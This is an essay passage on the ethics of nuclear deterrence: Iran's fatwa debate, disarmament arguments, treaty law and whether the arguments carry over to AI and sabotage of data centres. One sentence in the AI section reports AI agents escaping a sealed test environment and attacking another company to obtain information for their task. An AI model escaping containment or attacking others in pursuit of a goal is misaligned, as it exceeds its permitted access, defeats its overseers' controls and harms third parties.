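- The Quran condemns those who spread corruption on earth by destroying crops and offspring.
- It also teaches that nobody bears another's guilt, so a weapon that punishes the innocent with the guilty is unlawful.
- Traditions about the conduct of war forbid attacks on women, children and the old.
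- Other traditions forbid poisoning an enemy's water, and some jurists compare this to radioactive fallout.

The ban on attacking women, children and the old is close to noncombatant immunity, and the verse about crops and offspring resembles the Methodist concern for creation. But all four are objections to exploding a bomb, and it takes a further argument to conclude that a country may not own one as a deterrent.

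Abdullah al-Daqqaq, who heads a Bahraini seminary in the Iranian city of Qom, used that gap in a letter to the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The text appears in ABNA's *Sheikh Abdullah al-Daqqaq's Request to the Supreme Leader for a Review*. He praised the fatwa's moral foundations but asked for a review because circumstances had changed. He quoted one verse telling believers to prepare whatever power they can to "terrify the enemy", which fairly describes deterrence, and another permitting them to answer an assault in kind. He accepted that any answer must still protect innocent lives. That is a serious difficulty for him, because a country that destroyed its enemy's cities in return for its own would be punishing people for their rulers' acts.

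Jurists also disagree about what force a fatwa has after its author dies. Naqvi, in *The atomic fatwa*, says that under Shia law a dead jurist's fatwa no longer binds the community, whereas a governmental decree stands until a successor repeals it. He thinks Khamenei's ban was only a fatwa. Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel*, by contrast, reports that Khamenei issued the ban as head of state and that it bound the armed forces. Either way, Mojtaba could change the policy, and by mid-November 2026 he had not said publicly whether the ban stood, according to Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*.

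Other clerics have been more outspoken. Vanguardia reports that Ali Sepahvand, who leads Friday prayers in the town of Kuhdasht, told worshippers that Iran must have nuclear weapons, and they chanted that nuclear deterrence was their inalienable right. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of military doctrine and of membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian still opposed building a bomb. In an interview published on 21 November, the foreign minister said that "for now, our doctrine has not changed", according to Shafaq News' *Iranian general*.

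The clerics who want a review are treating the ban as conditional, much as John Paul II treated his permission. The wars of 2025 and 2026 may well have shown that Iran is less safe without the bomb than Khamenei had hoped, but they did not make an Iranian bomb any less likely to kill children.

### Interfaith statements

Before the 2015 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 26 leaders from eight faiths wrote, "Security policies based on the threat of the use of nuclear weapons are immoral." Christian Today reported their statement in *Faith leaders call for worldwide ban on nuclear weapons*. The *Joint Interfaith Statement to the Third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) praised the countries that had joined the treaty banning the weapons and appealed to the sanctity of life.

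In April 2026, 109 organisations endorsed the *Joint Interfaith Statement on the Occasion of the 11th Review Conference* (2026). Most are Christian, such as the World Council of Churches, but some are not, such as Soka Gakkai International. They wrote that the world had survived because "we have been lucky", which is the argument from risk. They also objected that whole populations learn to accept "the threat of annihilation as a condition of their security", and called this a spiritual sickness. This objection resembles the argument from hostages, but it emphasises what deterrence does to the people it protects. Walzer would want evidence of this sickness, since he saw no sign that deterrence had made anyone more barbarous.

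The signatories called nuclear weapons a betrayal of the duty to care for one another and for the earth. They asked for verifiable reductions, a moratorium on new warheads and negotiations that include every nuclear-armed state, but they did not ask any government to disarm on its own.

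## What a state that already has the weapons would have to do

The 109 organisations that endorsed the interfaith statement of April 2026 condemned nuclear weapons, but a government that agreed with them would still have to decide what to do with its own. A man who decides he should never have bought a gun can hand it in to the police, and nobody is likely to die as a result. But if a nuclear power gives up its weapons, its rivals may attack it or its allies, and allies without its protection may build bombs themselves.

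If danger is the only thing wrong with possessing nuclear weapons, a government that keeps its arsenal until it can safely disarm is like a man who has pulled the pin out of a grenade in a crowded room. He should not have pulled it, but he would be wrong to let go now. The man has no plan to throw the grenade, however, whereas a deterrent needs people who are ready to fire. If the argument from intention is sound, the government does wrong every day that it keeps its war plans, even while it looks for a safe way to disarm.

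### Renouncing them at once

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought Western governments had a duty to disarm immediately, whatever Moscow did, according to Roger Ruston's review of their 1987 book. They rejected even a temporary deterrent meant as a step towards mutual disarmament. In their view, politicians, submarine commanders and ordinary citizens all had to leave any situation in which they were cooperating with nuclear preparations.

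Dismantling thousands of warheads takes years, but a government could almost immediately stop planning to use them. Within weeks it could recall its submarines, cancel its launch orders and start separating warheads from missiles.

In *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil*, Grisez (1982) accepted that disarming would be dangerous. As in the 1987 book, he expected the Soviet Union to dominate a disarmed West and, if necessary, to fight terrible wars against competitors such as China. He called Soviet domination of the world a "frightful evil" that some people should be ready to die to prevent. But he denied that anyone could weigh it against the evil of intending mass murder, and summed up his position as "Better anything than mortal sin."

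He also predicted that the Soviet leaders would find their victory awkward, because they would no longer have an enemy to blame for their own failure to create heaven on earth. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that they would want such a victory. He thought a government that could barely cope with Poland and East Germany would hardly relish running the richer countries of the West.

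Finnis argues in *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation* that citizens of a nuclear-armed state should, in the meantime, pay their taxes, because the money goes into a general fund and withholding it would only make other people pay more. He allows them to vote for a candidate who supports the deterrent, if the purpose is to keep out somebody worse, but not to support the deterrent itself or any other national policy that depends on the balance of power it maintains. That last rule is extremely demanding, since during the Cold War it would have ruled out supporting much of Western foreign policy.

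Finnis also warned campaigners to be honest about the likely consequences of disarming. Voters who had backed disarmament without expecting Soviet domination might panic when it looked imminent and demand the weapons back, and the rush to rearm might start the war everyone feared.

Anyone who accepts an absolute ban on intending to kill the innocent will find it hard to avoid this conclusion. But much of the harm would fall on people who had never threatened anybody, such as children in West Germany. Grisez could answer that Moscow would be responsible for what it did to them, but an official whose job was to protect those children might not find that good enough.

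### Keeping them only while negotiating them away

Under conditional acceptance, the usual Catholic view from 1982, a government may keep its nuclear weapons as long as it is working to get rid of everyone's. According to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, Archbishop Joseph Bernardin opened the work of the American bishops' committee on war and peace with one ground rule, that the committee would never support unilateral nuclear disarmament.

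Grisez objected to the word "tolerate". In traditional moral theology, he explained, to tolerate a wrong is to permit somebody else's wrongdoing without choosing it, as a government might permit a religion it considered false for the sake of religious liberty. Nobody can tolerate his own wrongdoing in this sense, because he can stop. This is a strong reply to anyone who admits that the deterrent includes a murderous intention but wants to keep it for a while. It has much less force against somebody who objects only to the risk.

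A more practical difficulty is that negotiation takes at least two governments. If Russia refuses to negotiate, an American government that keeps making sincere offers may apparently keep its arsenal forever, and Russia can excuse keeping its own by complaining about the American offers. To be useful, the condition has to require steps that a government can take without waiting for a treaty.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts about a week later. The two countries acted without a treaty or inspections, but both kept their ability to retaliate, so neither was taking a great risk.

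Progress since then has been much harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks this spring reviewing the treaty and failed to agree on a final document. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the negotiators had already removed or weakened several passages on disarmament. One was the principle that the members' 1995 agreement to extend the treaty indefinitely "does not imply indefinite possession". A government that was keeping its weapons only until it could negotiate them away should have had no trouble accepting that principle.

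### Keeping them as a lesser evil in a lasting emergency

Michael Walzer thought that deterrence was immoral but that a state might have to practise it anyway. He had developed the idea of a supreme emergency to judge the British bombing of German cities. In his view, a country may deliberately attack civilians only if it faces an imminent and exceptionally horrifying danger, such as a Nazi conquest, and has no other way to resist. He thought Britain met this test in 1940 and 1941, when it was losing the war and bombers were its only means of attacking Germany. But most of the German victims died after the danger had passed, when he thought the bombing was no longer excusable.

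Michael Walzer argued that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency "a permanent condition", because a country without a deterrent would always be open to nuclear blackmail or destruction. In his view, a threat to do something terrible may be defensible if it prevents the terrible thing, but a government must also be ready to drop the threat as soon as it finds another way to stay at peace.

Calling the nuclear emergency "permanent" is a problem because an emergency that may last for centuries has no clear end point. In 1940 people could say what would end the emergency, and Walzer used that point to condemn the later raids. The rivals also partly create the nuclear emergency themselves, because American missiles are a large part of the danger that Russian missiles deter, and vice versa. This gives both countries a reason to treat ending the emergency as urgent, though it does not oblige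 either to disarm alone.

The present nuclear powers also can't easily reserve this excuse for themselves. McMahan pointed out that most arguments for a deterrent could be made by any country, since they don't rely on anything unique to the one that has it. Ukraine in 2022 faced a more immediate danger than the United States has faced for decades. If a lasting emergency entitles the United States to nuclear weapons, it is hard to explain why Ukraine or Taiwan should not have them too.

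Walzer thought that killing innocent people remained wrong even in an emergency. He said that the bomber crews had done what their role required and still had to bear guilt for killing unjustly. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered this close to "intellectual suicide", like saying that a claim can be true in theology and false in philosophy. That seems too harsh, because people forced to choose between two terrible options often feel that they did wrong whichever they chose. But a government cannot use that feeling to decide which option to choose, and if it repeatedly admits its guilt while renewing its missiles, it is not taking that guilt very seriously.

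### Keeping them within strict limits

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye was in charge of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, and wondered at the time whether he was morally justified in what he was doing. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, restates the answer he first published in 1986. He thinks a moral judgement has to consider intentions, means and consequences together, and that having dirty hands is better than "a purity that leads to having no hands at all". His conditions for a just deterrent are five maxims:

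- Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimise harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

*The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing 2023) traces these maxims to Nye's belief that future generations deserve roughly the same chance of survival as people alive now. Nye does not think this requires eliminating all risk. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that if the annual risk started at 1 per cent and governments cut it by a fifth every year, the total risk for all time would be only about 5 per cent. Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that risk.

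The result depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If governments cut it by only a twentieth each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent, and if they cut it by a hundredth, about 63 per cent. The president of the UN General Assembly said that, for the first time since 1972, there are no binding limits on strategic arsenals (UA.News, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026). So it is doubtful that the risk is falling at all. If it is not, Nye's own standard would condemn much of what the nuclear powers are doing.

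He does show how a country could rely on the weapons less. He argues that American troops in South Korea and Japan protect those countries better than nuclear weapons on their soil would, because an attacker would have to kill Americans. The small garrison in West Berlin could never have defended the city, but it deterred an attack in the same way for forty years.

Nye is less worried about targeting than Sagan is. He calls the central difficulty of deterrence the "usability paradox": a deterrent needs some prospect of use, but weapons that seem easy to use make war more likely. Small, accurate warheads might spare civilians, but they might also tempt a leader to regard them as normal weapons, so Nye thinks that preventing nuclear war protects innocent people more than changing the targets does. If he is right about the danger, this priority makes sense for someone concerned with risk. But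 someone who accepts the argument from intention would put targeting first, because a maxim about minimising harm does not clearly forbid a plan to destroy Moscow as a last resort.

Sagan supports Nye's practical advice and, like him, opposes unilateral American disarmament, but he wants stricter rules and more serious work towards abolition. He describes a secret war game from the Obama years in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltic states. One group of officials chose to hit back with conventional weapons. Other senior officials preferred to launch nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. They were willing to do this in a game, without the panic of a real crisis, so written limits on using nuclear weapons may not hold in a real one.

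Some opponents of today's arsenals could accept a strictly limited one. McMahan wanted the United States to give up its deterrent, but he left open whether keeping an arsenal just large enough to deter a nuclear attack would be even better.

### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

Nye objects to abolition partly because "nuclear knowledge cannot be abolished". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a speech reported in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) that eliminating the weapons is the only guarantee against their use. But even elimination is not a complete guarantee if countries can build them again. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books worried that small states, or even bandits, could then extort concessions from great powers that had disarmed.

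One reply is that building a bomb takes more than knowledge. It also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are made in large plants that inspectors can watch. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapon designers also depend on skills they learn from one another and could lose if nobody practised them. Losing those skills would delay a government that cheated, but probably not stop it, since several countries have learned to make bombs with little help.

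Chemical weapons are an encouraging precedent. Chemists still know how to make nerve gas, but the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. It could do so safely because it had other ways to deter a chemical attack. But a country that secretly kept ten nuclear warheads in a disarmed world would have a much greater advantage than one that kept some nerve gas.

The objection is a good reason for strict inspection and careful disarmament, but it does not justify possession, since a country can know how to build warheads without having any, as Japan does.

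### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government had made six bombs in secret and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He had the bombs dismantled, brought South Africa into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and told parliament what he had done in March 1993. International inspectors then checked the records and the uranium.

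South Africa's disarmament shows that a state can give up its weapons completely without waiting for anyone else, and let outsiders verify it afterwards. It is also relevant to the objection about knowledge, because South Africa kept its scientists and much of its bomb-grade uranium but has not rebuilt the weapons in 35 years.

But de Klerk had an unusually easy choice. No neighbour had nuclear weapons, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end his country's isolation, and many people suspect that he did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. We can therefore learn little from South Africa about what would happen if India disarmed while Pakistan did not.

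Ukraine had far more to fear. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had transferred all the warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

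Nye thinks the many people who conclude that Ukraine should have kept the weapons oversimplify the history. The warheads were not ready for Ukraine to use, and reworking the nuclear material would have taken time and expertise. Moscow also held the launch codes. An attempt to take control might have provoked an earlier Russian attack, because a state is especially exposed when it is close to having a bomb but does not yet have one, a period Nye calls the "valley of vulnerability".

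Ukraine never fully possessed nuclear weapons and did not give up a working deterrent. Its case still shows that a nuclear power can break its promises to a country that has handed over its warheads, and that the other signatories may send weapons and money rather than troops. A government considering negotiating away its arsenal could reasonably want stronger commitments than those in the Budapest Memorandum.

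### From use to possession in international law

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's advisory opinion of July 1996 said that threatening or using them would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But the court could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances.

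The case the court left open resembles Walzer's supreme emergency but is broader. Walzer was thinking of the defeat of a decent society by an enemy like the Nazis, while the court referred to the survival of any state, which would have included Nazi Germany in April 1945.

The judges also held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. This is close to a legal version of the Wrongful Intentions Principle, although it concerns threats and not private plans. Some governments had argued that possessing nuclear weapons is itself an unlawful threat. The court said that possession may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use the weapons, but it declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. It did find unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

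The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further in 2018. Its General Comment 36, on the right to life, says that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with that right and possibly a crime under international law. It also says that states must not acquire or stockpile weapons of mass destruction and must destroy existing stockpiles. Like the court's opinion, the comment is influential but not binding, and the committee weakened its demand by adding the qualification "in accordance with their international obligations". Nuclear powers can answer that they have never accepted an obligation to disarm by a particular date. In an earlier comment, from 1984, the committee had said outright that possession should be prohibited and recognised as a crime against humanity.

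The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds the countries that join it even when national survival is at stake, the case the court had left open. It was adopted on 7 July 2017 and took effect on 22 January 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Under Article 1, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. The article also forbids using or threatening to use them, helping anyone else to do any of these things, and letting another country station its weapons on the party's territory.

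A nuclear-armed state may join the treaty before it has disarmed. Article 4 requires it to take its weapons out of operation immediately and then destroy them on a fixed schedule, which the parties agreed in 2022 may last no more than ten years. The treaty therefore treats a warhead awaiting dismantlement differently from one ready to fire. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez wanted a government to take roughly the steps in Article 4, though the treaty's parties did not have to agree with their reasons.

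The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the treaty's adoption that they did not intend ever to join. They said it ignored the realities of international security and was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty later added that the ban might undermine that older treaty. The parties to the ban reply that it complements the older treaty, which already requires its members to pursue disarmament. They seem to be right, since a country can belong to both. The ban is incompatible with deterrence, but its supporters intended it to be, so that objection will persuade only people who already think deterrence works.

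The treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and that 46 more countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties adopted a declaration in which, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they criticized "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" because deterrence creates unacceptable risks and undermines disarmament. Those reasons belong to the argument from risk, so a defender of deterrence can dispute them without defending a plan to kill civilians.

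The parties also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of financial help, but put off creating a trust fund for them. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed to two states that still have nuclear weapons: Britain, which had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France, which had expanded its law on compensation for test victims.

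## Whether the arguments from intention and hostages apply to AI

The treaty banning nuclear weapons can forbid possession because the weapons have hardly any use except in war. The arguments from intention and hostages depend on what a holder plans to do to civilians, or gains by endangering them. The owner of a very dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system may have no plan to harm civilians and may want nothing from any government. People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, usually because they think it is about as dangerous, but danger alone does not make these arguments apply.

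### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk has called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have both suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for regulating AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the most powerful models to nuclear material that somebody could turn into weapons, according to Minval Politika's summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

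Kluth compares the rivalry over AI to the nuclear one in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, using Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but either can make a fire more likely by provoking or misjudging the other. Kluth thinks AI companies and the American and Chinese governments are in a similar position.

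The American president can order a nuclear launch alone. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that might help others do great harm. She thinks the comparison fails in other ways. Altman and Amodei, unlike the president, are not elected. Armed forces also guard their warheads closely, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models.

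All of these people are comparing danger, rivalry or control. None of them claims that OpenAI keeps a list of cities to destroy.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the comparison "ridiculous" at a conference in Cannes in February 2024. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports him saying that AI was meant to make people smarter, while nuclear weapons were "designed to wipe out entire cities". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, replied that his own concern was a possible disaster, not a certain one. That is a reasonable defence of worrying about AI, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point about design.

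Francesca Rossi of IBM made a more useful objection at the same event. She said that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications. On her view, a warhead should be compared to a particular weapon that contains AI, and AI as a whole to something more like nuclear physics.

The fullest case against the comparison comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They give three reasons:

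- AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, while the most important application of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China.
- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as the systems improve.

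Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all". They were writing about regulation, and only their first reason has much to do with whether possession is wrong. If chips are easy to smuggle, a ban on powerful AI will be hard to enforce, but an act can be wrong even where no one can enforce a ban on it, as murder would be in a country with no police.

Klyman and Piliero's first reason is a good one, though it does not make AI harmless. They point out that a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, whereas they see a hard line between using nuclear technology to make electricity and using it to make bombs. That line is a little less sharp than they suggest, since Japan's civilian nuclear programme has tonnes of separated plutonium that could be used in bombs. But they are right that nobody can sort AI models into peaceful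 and harmful ones by what they can do.

### Checking the features

The two arguments fit nuclear arsenals well because of four features. The table compares nuclear arsenals on those features with general-purpose AI, weapons that use AI, and a possible superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks).

| Feature | Nuclear arsenals | General-purpose AI | Weapons that use AI | Superintelligence |
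|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for mass killing | Yes | No | Some | Not necessarily |
| Standing plan to kill civilians if provoked | Hard to avoid | Not normally | Depends on targets and orders | Depends on the holder |
| Civilians endangered to control their government | Usually | Not normally | Depends on the threat | Depends on the holder |
| Peaceful uses | Hardly any | Most of its uses | Few | Possibly very many |

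Neither argument requires the weapon to have been designed for killing. A man who plans to stab his neighbour with a kitchen knife has the same murderous intention as one who has bought a gun for the purpose. Design still matters because it affects whether the holder has a reason to keep the weapon after giving up the plan. A government that stopped planning to use its warheads would have little reason to keep them, but one that gave up a plan to attack a city with a general-purpose AI system could still use the system for other work, such as processing tax returns.

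For this reason, objecting to nuclear war plans comes close to objecting to nuclear possession, whereas someone can usually object to a murderous plan involving AI without coming close to objecting to having AI.

The seller and buyer of the same general-purpose model can disagree about its purpose. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after resisting uses connected to lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. A hospital that uses the model to read scans has no part in what an air force might do with it, whereas everyone who maintains a nuclear missile helps sustain the same threat.

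AI companies do expose people to harm. Gibbons reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. But nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, and the company was not using Hugging Face's staff to put pressure on anyone. If OpenAI wronged them, it did so through carelessness, which falls under the argument from risk.

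### When AI is part of the weapon

Weapons that use AI are easier to compare with warheads, since their makers do intend them for fighting. Neither argument gives much reason to object to AI-guided drones that attack only tanks. But if their owner has prepared orders to send ten thousand drones into a city in reprisal, the argument from intention applies to the owner just as it would to a nuclear power.

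The clearest case is an AI system that controls nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system, the "dead hand", that could partly automate retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

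An enemy may guess that Kavka's good and rational leader would not retaliate, and a machine that launches automatically removes that doubt. There is still an intention to retaliate, though, and as Walzer said of such machines, it belongs to the people who arranged the retaliation. Automation also makes bluffing harder. A prime minister can write a secret letter telling her commander not to fire, but a leader who has switched on an automatic system is bluffing only if she has also found a way to disable it.

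The argument from intention applies to an automated deterrent at least as strongly as to an ordinary one. But this seems to be an objection to possessing the missiles rather than the AI, because the same software would threaten nobody if the silo were empty.

### Holding AI in order to coerce

Superintelligence might change this by giving its holder new ways to kill or dominate. Horowitz and Kahn consider it an ambiguous and unproven idea, but they accept that it might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Some writers go further and expect a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as the ability to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. They think a single breakthrough may not be enough to secure it, because a rival only slightly behind could catch up, steal the model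 or sabotage the project.

A state with such an advantage would not need to threaten civilians. It might use AI to find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a large lead in AI could undermine a rival's deterrent in ways like these. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. If he is wrong, the leading state could disarm its rival and dictate terms. That would gravely wrong people who wanted to govern themselves, but it would not involve planning to massacre them, so neither argument would apply unless the leading state backed its terms with a threat to the population.

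Suppose instead that a government uses an advanced AI system to break into the controls of a neighbour's power grid. It threatens to shut the grid down in January unless the neighbour gives up a disputed province. The people who depend on heating and hospital equipment are now hostages, because the plan works only if their government cares what happens to them.

It is less certain that the government intends to kill them. The government could say that it wants the cold and inconvenience to cause an outcry, and that any deaths would be a side effect. That may be sincere, but a government that chose January because more people would die then could not use that excuse.

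A state with superintelligence might frighten its rivals into obedience even if it made no demands. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Brodie similarly remarked that merely having nuclear weapons is enough to deter. But the people such a state could hurt would be its hostages only if it was using the danger to influence their government. The United States could hurt the people of Toronto, for example, but that does not make them its hostages.

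### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for states to threaten each other over AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. They therefore expected rivals to see any serious attempt to build one as a threat to their survival, and to sabotage it if they could.

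Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to turn this expected sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to race ahead would know that its rivals might secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, physically damage its data centres. They mainly wanted to deter what they called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of a recursion and a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

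The 2025 strategy argues that threatening to attack data centres is practical because they cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. It calls for governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, follow an agreed sequence of escalating responses, and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing. It also advises countries to build data centres far from cities.

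Threatening to sabotage AI projects is morally quite different from threatening to retaliate against a population. The targets are machines, and a raid on a data centre would succeed just as well if all the staff had gone home. Their deaths would therefore not be part of the plan, as with Anscombe's munitions factory. The advice to build in remote places would keep people away from the danger, unlike tying babies to bumpers. The plan also avoids Kavka's paradox, because a saboteur who wrecks a dangerous project has achieved the purpose of the threat. If it is right to make the threat, there may be a good reason to carry it out.

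An attack on a data centre could still harm civilians, since the centre may also hold a hospital's records or share a power line with a town. The attack would also have to be proportionate to the danger it averted. But just war thinkers ordinarily raise the same issues about bombing a factory or a railway.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the state trying to dominate the others is the aggressor. Their reply is convincing if the rival is about to seize control of the world. It is much weaker if the rival is trying to cure cancer or is years from success, and the attacker may not know which of these situations it faces. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability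 Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it hard to observe each other's progress reliably.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is less reassuring now, because five months later the attacks went beyond equipment, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader.

### How the nuclear threat comes back

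Rehman also objects that the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter governments. A country loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or its rivals wreck it, so a government that thought it had a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also say that rivals could show they were willing to escalate further.

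Much depends on what "further" means. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critical essay, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could strike the other's AI programme effectively without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state would have to choose between making a threat that is not credible and threatening to use nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that MAIM would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence.

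Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the system would become more dangerous over time. Computer security at AI projects may improve until rivals can no longer get in, partly because developers can use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in it. The only way to stop a project would then be to fire missiles at it. A government might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its opponent was training a superintelligence there, and start a nuclear war.

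They add that MAIM works only if all the important governments believe in it, and there is always one that doesn't. It would also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without enormous data centres. But they do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

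Hendrycks and Khoja think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a fair answer to much of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, though a policy of attacking data centres surely adds some dangers.

Their objection is about escalation, so it belongs to the argument from risk: two governments could end up in a nuclear war that neither had planned. The arguments from intention and hostages become relevant if escalation is part of the threat. A government might warn its rival that continuing to build a superintelligence would lead to war, and count on the rival's fear for its cities to make the warning effective. The threat would then depend on the danger to cities, as Walzer thought the threat of limited nuclear war did.

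The country building the superintelligence might do the same. As an example of useful ambiguity, Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A government could extend that warning to attacks on its data centres. It would then be protecting its machines by endangering the other country's people.

### What the holder must be planning

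The argument from intention applies to a holder of AI only if the holder has decided to kill noncombatants under some condition, whether as an end or as a means. This includes a holder who has set a machine to do the killing. It does not include one who merely foresees that an attack on a data centre may kill a night watchman, or who only owns a model that somebody else could use to make a nerve agent.

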